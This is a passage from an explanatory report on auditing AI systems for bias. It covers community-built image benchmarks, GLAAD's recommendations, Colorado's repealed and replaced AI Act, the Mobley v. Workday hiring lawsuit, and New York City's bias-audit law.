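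A more serious flaw in verification by vote is that, in a few cases, most verifiers did not understand the harm in a report even though all the researchers did. Deng and colleagues suspect that the people who wrote these reports belonged to groups with few members among the verifiers. A company that discarded low-scoring reports would lose some of the knowledge it had recruited users to provide. The forum is a better guide in such cases because people explain why they disagree.

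*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with eBay staff, adds AI agents that suggest scenarios, point out possible failures, draft reports and combine findings on a dashboard for developers. The agents could save users a lot of work, but they could also narrow the search again if people mostly check for harms that the agents already recognise.

### Three organisations define a good picture

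*Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft project that is the closest recent equivalent to a community-built benchmark. Microsoft designed the process and funded three organisations to take part. They respectively represent people with vision impairments in Kenya, people of short stature in Kenya, and people with dwarfism in the United States. A project lead from each organisation worked on the project three days a week for three months.

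The leads first chose about ten photographs that portrayed their community well and explained why. After consulting other members, they assembled a library of 400 pictures. The suggested structure was five themes with four sub-themes each and about 20 pictures per sub-theme, but the organisations could depart from it. Software turned the leads' explanations into prompts, and the researchers ran 100 of these prompts per community on GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4 Ultra and Stable Diffusion 3.5. The leads rated the roughly 300 resulting pictures from 1 to 5.

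One picture was supposed to show a teacher of short stature at a blackboard. The Kenyan lead rated it "bad" because the teacher looked like a child in uniform. She also pointed out that someone could easily fall off the stool in the picture, because it wasn't the folding kind with a second step that her members use. Software that checks whether a picture contains a stool would have missed this problem.

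The ratings covered the whole scale, but they record preferences and do not rank the three generators. The researchers had removed clearly offensive pictures beforehand, so the ratings would understate how often the generators fail. OpenAI has also released newer image models since. The libraries may stay useful longer, because developers can reuse their prompts and explanations on any later model.

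### When members disagree

At a workshop in Nairobi, 16 people with vision impairments worried that pictures of blind people in rural settings would reinforce stereotypes. They also recognised that leaving such pictures out could marginalise rural members of the community, none of whom were at the workshop. The project lead proposed consulting them. On later visits he was surprised to meet many blind farmers, and he added farming to the library.

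A vote at the workshop might have excluded those farmers from the organisation's idea of a good picture. The other organisations' consultations also had gaps. The Kenyan group for people of short stature did not hear from its elderly members, and the American group did not hear from its LGBTQ members. An advocacy organisation is still a better partner than a few strangers who share a diagnosis, because it can reach and consult its members, but an audit should state who was missing.

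Some disagreements have no correct answer. The American lead wanted some pictures to show strangers staring at people with dwarfism, because that is true to life, although the project was meant to define positive representation. Participants in *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images* (Mack, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) wanted the people in pictures to "look" disabled, which sometimes led them back to stereotypes. Judging a set of pictures together would ease both problems, since a set can include people with and without visible equipment, and both friendly and hostile strangers.

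The same applies to text, as with the annotators who disagreed about reclaimed slurs. When community members disagree, an audit that reports the disagreement is more useful to developers than one that reports an average. Developers might then offer users a choice, or let the people in a particular forum decide.

### GLAAD's proposal

GLAAD, an American group that campaigns on how the media portray LGBTQ people, published a framework for AI companies in June 2026. GLAAD's *Build for Everyone* (2026) makes five main recommendations:

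- Represent LGBTQ people accurately in training data.
- Audit AI agents so that they do not automate discrimination.
- Keep people involved in content moderation.
- Never guess or track a user's sexual orientation or gender identity.
- Work with civil society groups early and pay them fairly.

The framework is an advocacy document that compiles research, journalism and GLAAD's own monitoring. Some of the evidence is old, such as a 2024 UNESCO finding that Meta's Llama 2 produced negative content about gay people about 70% of the time. GLAAD acknowledges this but says companies disclose too little for outsiders to tell whether newer models have the same faults. This claim is fair for training data but overstated for behaviour, because anyone with access to a newer model can repeat UNESCO's test.

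In a more recent example, an updated Llama 4 recommended conversion "therapy", a discredited practice meant to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. Axios' *GLAAD warns AI could deepen anti-LGBTQ bias* (2026) reported this but quoted no response from Meta or any other developer. GLAAD's earlier work on social media began with a general report and later graded individual companies. Similar grades for AI would put more pressure on developers than recommendations they don't have to answer.

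The recommendation on privacy also makes audits harder. A company that doesn't know which users are gay can't easily check whether its product serves them worse. Partnership on AI's *AI Bias Is Putting LGBTQIA+ People at Risk* describes combining fairness with privacy as a problem the organisation has worked on for years. Volunteers who disclose their identity for an audit partly solve this, since the company then doesn't need to infer anyone else's.

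### When the chatbot adapts to each user

The image audits gave every user the same generator, but a chatbot that remembers its users may behave differently with each of them. In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, Cha (2026) argues that many audits are based on the false assumptions that auditors can define harm without observing real use, that members of a group experience it alike, and that it stays the same over time.

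If a chatbot learns a user's background and starts recommending dishes from that culture, the user may like this at first and later find it reductive, while a cousin with the same background may never mind. An audit that sends one question to a chatbot with no memory would miss both the user's change of mind and the difference between the cousins. OpenAI's test of names in ChatGPT has the same limitation. Cha's argument applies to such ambiguous cases, not to slurs and explicit stereotypes, which ordinary audits can still test for.

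An obvious reply is that a chatbot could learn what each person finds harmful. Cha answers that this would cost some users much more than others:

- People whose views match the chatbot's defaults rarely need to correct it. Others have to see the unwelcome answer, object and explain, often without knowing whether it will make any difference.
- The explanation can reveal religion, ethnicity or income. Even a user who only objects may give the system enough information to guess.

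Users who refuse personalisation get answers designed around the majority, while those who accept it may get stereotyped answers. Cha cites research in which GPT was more likely to recommend *Black Panther* to users with names associated with Black people.

The argument is plausible, but Cha presents no new data on how large these burdens are. Researchers could estimate the labour by counting how many times users from different groups have to correct a chatbot before it stops repeating a mistake. That study would itself need sensitive information about those users.

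Cha proposes letting users flag a harmful answer during the conversation and choose whether to explain why. They could also adopt, edit or reject descriptions of harm written by others instead of writing their own. Participation would be voluntary. But people may not trust a large company with these reports, and Cha concedes that a changing, personal definition of harm makes it hard to hold anyone accountable. A regulator needs a test that gives the same result no matter who runs it, so these flags could only supplement fixed audits.

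### Pay and power

Qadri and colleagues paid participants the local equivalent of $300 for three hours of discussion and a survey. Microsoft paid its partner organisations under contract. Paying participants would be harder on a public auditing site. WeAudit's students tried five sets of prompts on average for each report they filed, so paying per report would leave much of their work unpaid. One practitioner worried that paying for exploration would attract people who only pretended to explore. Paying for sessions of a fixed length would avoid most of these problems and would not penalise someone who looked carefully and found nothing.

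Payment doesn't give participants any say over the product. The practitioners who reviewed WeAudit's reports explained how they might use them, but the reports were about Stable Diffusion, not their own systems. Some would prioritize findings that surprised other users, and one reasoned that these could attract attention on social media. Deng's team interpreted this as a wish to avoid bad publicity. A harm that people have complained about for years would then get lower priority because it no longer surprises anyone. Disabled people objected to the wheelchair in 2024, for example, and all 17 generators in the 2026 benchmark still drew it.

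Focus group participants lack the leverage that Wikipedia's editors had over the AI summaries, and an advocacy group has only publicity. Deng and colleagues suggest tools for collective action that do not depend on the developer, and legal protection for outsiders who audit the developer's systems. Contracts could also help if they let participants publish their findings and required the company to say by a set date what it had changed. The participants could then run the same prompts again.

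## Colorado's repealed AI Act and the Workday case

Community auditors can tell a company that its system treats a group badly, but they cannot force it to respond, as a statute or lawsuit sometimes can. Colorado passed the first broad American law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024 and replaced it with a narrower one two years later, before anyone had enforced it. In California, a federal court is considering whether Workday, which sells hiring software, can be liable for discrimination when its customers reject applicants.

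### What the 2024 act required

Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 in May 2024 despite reservations. The act defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and disfavours people because of a protected characteristic. Protected characteristics included race, sex, age and disability, as well as limited English proficiency and reproductive health. The definition excluded the use of AI to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

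The act covered "high-risk" systems, those that were a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, medical care and similar matters. Developers had to document a system's uses, testing, data and risks for the companies that deployed it. Deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), they could show such care by running a risk management programme based on a federal framework. Under this standard, a company is at fault for ignoring a risk it knew about or should have foreseen, not for every unequal result.

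Under Colorado's repealed AI Act, a supermarket chain that used software to rank applicants for cashier jobs would have had to write an impact assessment at least once a year. The assessment would have covered the software's purpose, its data, the risk of discrimination and the measures against it. If the chain discovered that the rankings discriminated, it would have had to tell the attorney general.

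These duties were due to begin on February 1, 2026. Legislators tried and failed to rewrite the act in the 2025 session, then postponed the start to June 30, 2026 in a special session that August. The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, so the old duties apparently remained law for the six months in between. They had no practical force because, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Attorney General Phil Weiser had said he would not enforce them that summer.

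### What the replacement dropped and kept

On May 14, 2026, Polis signed *Senate Bill 26-189*, which regulates "automated decision-making technology" instead of AI and removes most of the earlier act's preventive duties.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Software's role in the decision | A substantial factor | More than a minimal factor, with an effect on the outcome |
| Duty of reasonable care against discrimination | Yes | No |
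| Risk management programme and impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | No |
| Notice to the people affected | Yes | Yes |
| A way to challenge the decision | Yes | Yes, including human review where commercially reasonable |

The new law requires less of companies but covers more of them. Goodwin says the threshold for the software's role is probably lower than under the old law, and notes that banks and credit unions have lost their exemptions.

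An employer must first give a job applicant clear notice that software will influence the decision, and it can do this by posting the notice publicly. If the employer rejects her, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's part in it in plain language. It must also tell her how to find out more, such as the product's name and the types of personal data the software used. She can have factual errors in that data corrected, but not the software's score or prediction. She can also ask for a person to reconsider the decision. That person must have the authority and training to overrule it, and must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply accept the software's output.

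An employer with 5,000 rejected applicants might argue that reviewing each case is not commercially reasonable. The attorney general has until January 1, 2027, to adopt rules on these rights, and those rules could limit that argument.

Even a full explanation won't show an applicant whether the software rejects women or older people more often, because she can't see anyone else's results. The old act's impact assessments addressed that question, and nothing in the new act replaces them.

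The law exempts software that only summarises information for human review, provided it produces no score, ranking or other inference that materially influences the outcome. In the experiment by Zollo and colleagues, a summariser gave white applicants an advantage without scoring anyone. An employer using such a tool could claim the exemption, and the applicant would have to argue that a warmer summary amounts to an inference.

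General-purpose chatbots are also exempt if nobody markets or intends them for use in consequential decisions and their usage policy forbids that use. A manager who pastes résumés into a chatbot to choose whom to interview intends that use, so the manager's employer probably could not rely on the exemption.

### Who pays when software discriminates

Only the attorney general can enforce the notice and review duties, and must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before taking action. The legislature set aside $46,190 for this work in the 2026–27 fiscal year, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time post. The law applies for only half of that year, but this is still very little for a statute that covers employers, lenders, landlords, insurers and schools.

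Applicants can still sue under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws. In those cases, the new act requires the court to divide fault between developer and deployer. For example, a court might award $200,000 and find the developer 75% at fault because its ranking penalised career breaks, and the employer 25% at fault because it ignored complaints:

developer's share = 0.75 × $200,000 = $150,000

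The act voids contract clauses that would make a software company's customer pay such a share. It also protects developers from liability when a customer uses a product in a way that the developer did not intend, document or advertise.

Goodwin expects this to encourage the testing the legislature stopped requiring, because each side will want evidence that it took care. That is plausible for a large vendor, but the incentive depends on applicants suing and having a realistic chance of winning.

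*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) describes a Connecticut law, in effect since October 1, 2026, that stops employers from citing their use of AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Mills calls it the strictest employer-liability provision in any state, but Colorado's new act contains a similar rule.

### The arguments over the repeal

Polis wanted the minimum regulation that would achieve the best outcome. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both acts, conceded that the first was "pretty aggressive" and said he had never meant to hurt a useful technology. According to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), Senate President James Coleman had a personal reason for supporting regulation. He once applied for a job as Rashad and heard nothing, then applied two weeks later as James and got it.

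Businesses had called the first act complex and burdensome. EPIC, a privacy and civil-liberties group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the new version removes important safety and testing requirements and exempts many of the organisations most likely to use such software. It also objects that people cannot sue companies that violate their rights under the act.

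EPIC has the stronger argument on prevention. Discrimination in hiring and lending was already illegal, and the 2024 act added a duty to look for it before someone complained. Some companies might have produced impact assessments that found nothing, as some fairness audits do, but Colorado dropped the requirement before anyone could learn how well it worked.

### xAI's lawsuit

In April 2026, xAI sued to block the 2024 act, arguing that parts of it violated the First Amendment's protection of speech and the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. The act's definition of discrimination helps explain the equal-protection claim. It included unequal impact but exempted efforts to increase diversity, so opponents could say that the state was pushing companies to take race into account. The US Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side.

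On April 27, the court barred the attorney general from starting any enforcement until 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The attorney general had agreed to this in a joint motion with xAI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The order also covers any replacement the legislature passed that session, so it could delay enforcement of the new act.

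The latest confirmed information on the case is from May, when xAI had signalled that it would file a new request, due by June 11. EPIC thought that the repeal might make some or all of xAI's claims moot. In particular, the new act drops the duty to prevent unequal impact, which was the main target of the equal-protection claim. xAI could still argue that the required notices compel speech, but states have long required companies to make factual disclosures to consumers.

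### Can a software vendor be liable?

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform starting in 2017 and every employer rejected him. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. No court has yet ruled on whether they do.

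Workday argued that federal employment law didn't apply to it because it sells software and is not an employer. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that defence in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The federal statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent, and a company becomes an agent when an employer delegates a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. Lin found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers had delegated this function, because he claimed that the software recommended some applicants and rejected others rather than mechanically applying the employer's criteria. It made no difference that software did this work instead of a person.

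Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical case in which a vendor designs a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges and sells it to employers who don't know its purpose. The employers have no discriminatory intent, so they can't be liable for intentional discrimination, and if the vendor is exempt as well, nobody is liable.

The example was pointed because Mobley graduated from Morehouse, a historically Black college. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, language models favoured candidates linked to Morehouse or Howard, but those were different systems, so the results provide little evidence about Workday's.

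The ruling has limits. Lin did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because it does not find workers for employers. She let Mobley's case go forward only on disparate impact, not on intentional discrimination. And at that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true.

### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025, Lin let Mobley invite other applicants to join the age claim. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020. People must opt in to a collective action, and more than 15,000 have done so. Workday objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that allegedly widespread discrimination is no reason to withhold notice from those it may have affected.

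Several rulings followed in 2026:

| Date | Ruling |
|---|---|
| March 6 | Job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law |
| June 1 (reported) | Workday can withhold its bias-testing data under attorney–client privilege |
| June 22 | Claims under California law can proceed |
| July 6 (reported) | Workday cannot appeal the age ruling before the case ends |

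The March ruling is important for the 15,000 but could be vulnerable on appeal. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that the age law gives applicants no such claim, according to HR Dive (2026). Lin gave weight to the EEOC's longstanding view that the law does give them one, and that support would weaken if the agency changed its position. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* (Bussing), an employment lawyer warns against reading much into the order, since it decided only which claims could continue.

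The June ruling on California law could have a wider effect. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that state law makes a vendor directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customer is also liable. Because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, applicants who live elsewhere may be able to rely on that law. But Lin removed a newly added claim about discrimination against Asian Americans and another about Workday's hiring of its own staff.

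The privilege ruling may hurt the plaintiffs most, because a company's own bias tests are probably the most direct evidence of whether its software disadvantages a group. The applicants now have to prove such a disadvantage with other evidence. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists both that ruling and a January hearing at which Lin said the evidence indicated that the applicants' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel".

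### Workday's attempt to break up the group

In September 2026, the applicants asked to bring further claims as a class action. On November 10, Workday opposed this and asked Lin to dissolve the age collective, which would leave each member to sue alone. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings.

To win a disparate-impact claim, applicants must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and prove that it caused the disparity. Workday says that they fall short on each:

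- The data contain no ages, so the applicants' expert did not analyse age at all.
- The case involves three features, which two companies built with different training data and which each customer switches on and configures for itself.
- The expert gave no opinion on causation, and for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that any of these features scored them.

The missing ages are a serious problem for the applicants, but they may be able to solve it. Graduation years and work histories usually show roughly how old someone is, and Mobley's résumé lists his graduation in 1995.

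Workday also points out that the applicants describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that did not. But people join such a case because employers rejected them, so their accounts would look much the same whatever the software did. A useful comparison would calculate how often each age group advanced among all applicants to each set of employers.

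### How much of this software is generative?

Very little of the disputed software was generative for most of the period the lawsuit covers. Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from a job posting and a résumé, compares them, and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", so it is a classifier even though it works with text. Fetch finds past applicants who might suit a new opening, and Spotlight grades applications from A to D.

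Spotlight has since changed. Workday's release note *Wednesday, 5th August* (2026) announces a version in which a large language model checks the résumé against each job requirement and explains its conclusions in plain language. Applicants who meet all the basic requirements get an A or B, and the others get a C or D. Workday made the feature available on August 7, 2026, only to customers who ask for it.

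The case therefore can't show whether language models discriminate in hiring. Its legal principle would apply to them, because Lin's reasoning depends on the function an employer delegates, not the type of software. The new explanations may help recruiters spot mistakes but are unlikely to reveal bias, since the written reasons that Karvonen and Marks examined never mentioned race or gender, even when one of them had changed the decision.

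### New York City's bias audits

New York City requires the comparison that Colorado dropped. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates in advance.

The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The combinations can reveal a disparity that the separate ratios hide. In this invented example, 100 people from each group apply:

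| Group | Applicants advanced |
|---|---|
| White men | 30 |
| White women | 50 |
| Black men | 50 |
| Black women | 30 |

Men and women both advance at a rate of 40%, as do white and Black applicants, so both ratios are 1.0. But Black women and white men each have a ratio of 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6.

The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has complied, although anyone suing under another law could use that figure as evidence. The audit need not cover age or disability, so it would not have tested the claim against Workday, which 15,000 people have joined.

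The law's coverage is also narrow. Under the city's rules, it applies to a tool only if the tool's score is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrides a human conclusion. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test. An employer that decides its tool isn't covered posts nothing, so outsiders can't tell it apart from one that is breaking the law.

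Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but the state comptroller's December 2025 audit found enforcement ineffective. The city department responsible had received only two complaints about such tools in two years. When auditors called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, three quarters of the calls never reached that department. The department had found one violation among the 32 companies it checked, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

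Complaints are a poor basis for enforcing this law because applicants rarely know that software scored them, let alone whether an audit exists. Colorado's notices could help applicants learn about the scoring, but its attorney general will also depend on complaints unless the office gets more staff.

Workday has published a similar audit of its use of Spotlight to hire its own staff. *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* reports that an outside firm found no evidence of disparate impact among applicants for jobs in the New York area between September 2025 and February 2026. The analysis covers five job profiles and leaves out applicants who did not state their race or gender. Workday cautions that customers may get different results. The audit ended before the language-model version came out.

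### Federal retreat and European delay

The federal government now opposes much of this law. In April 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcing civil rights laws, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. The Justice Department's later opinion against the Uniform Guidelines and the EEOC's move to rescind them are part of the same policy. An executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot repeal a statute, so private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still bring these claims. But they have lost the support of federal agencies, which can demand an employer's records before suing. Mobley's lawyers have spent years seeking data from Workday.

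A second order, in December 2025, targeted state AI laws. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and singled out Colorado's on the grounds that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to give false results. That argument has some merit for a model that answers factual questions, such as which sex holds most jobs in an occupation. It has much less merit for a hiring tool, because whether to interview someone is a decision, not a fact the tool could misreport.

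The European Union, whose AI Act partly inspired Colorado's first law, has kept its rules but postponed them. The Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Providers must manage its risks, examine its training data for possible bias and design it for human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 the EU's institutions agreed to delay them until December 2, 2027 for hiring systems. Until then, European discrimination law still applies to employers, but providers have no duty under the Act to look for bias in advance.

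### Why the law reaches decisions before pictures

A discrimination claim usually requires someone who lost an opportunity because of a decision about them. The definitions in Colorado's new act reflect this, covering only software that processes personal data and influences a decision about an individual in one of seven areas, such as employment, housing or health care. An image generator that draws nearly every doctor as a white man does neither. The act also expressly excludes advertising, search and content moderation, so it does not protect gay users whose posts a filter keeps deleting.

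European law has a similar gap. EU equality directives, which apply to fields such as work and access to services, define direct discrimination as treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation. The 2004 directive on equal treatment of men and women in goods and services excludes the content of media and advertising. A user might still argue that a generator provides worse service to one group, for example if it understands requests in one dialect less well. That claim would be about the service the user received, not about how the pictures portray anyone.

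Words can count as discrimination when they are closely tied to a decision. In *Feryn* (2008), the European Court of Justice held that an employer discriminated by saying publicly that it would not hire immigrants, even though nobody had identified a rejected applicant. The statement was likely to deter people from applying. An AI-written job advert that asked for "young men" could fall under the same principle, but a stereotyped picture in a school presentation has no such link to a job. Harassment law usually requires a target, so it fits the women whose photographs Grok sexualised better than it fits women in general.

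It is also hard to write a legal test for stereotyping in generated images. The harm accumulates over millions of images, and no single one causes much of it. A court would need a standard for how often a generator should depict each group, and researchers still disagree about whether the proportions should match the workforce, match the training data or be equal. A government that set the proportions would be regulating expression, and in the United States it would almost certainly face a First Amendment challenge.

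The US government has also tried to influence what models depict through its purchasing. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It objects to a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers, an example that closely matches the complaints about Gemini. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that models should not favour, and its examples concern corrections for bias that went too far. It doesn't require agencies to check whether a model draws every scientist as a man. The order applies only to federal purchases, so companies that don't sell to agencies can ignore it.
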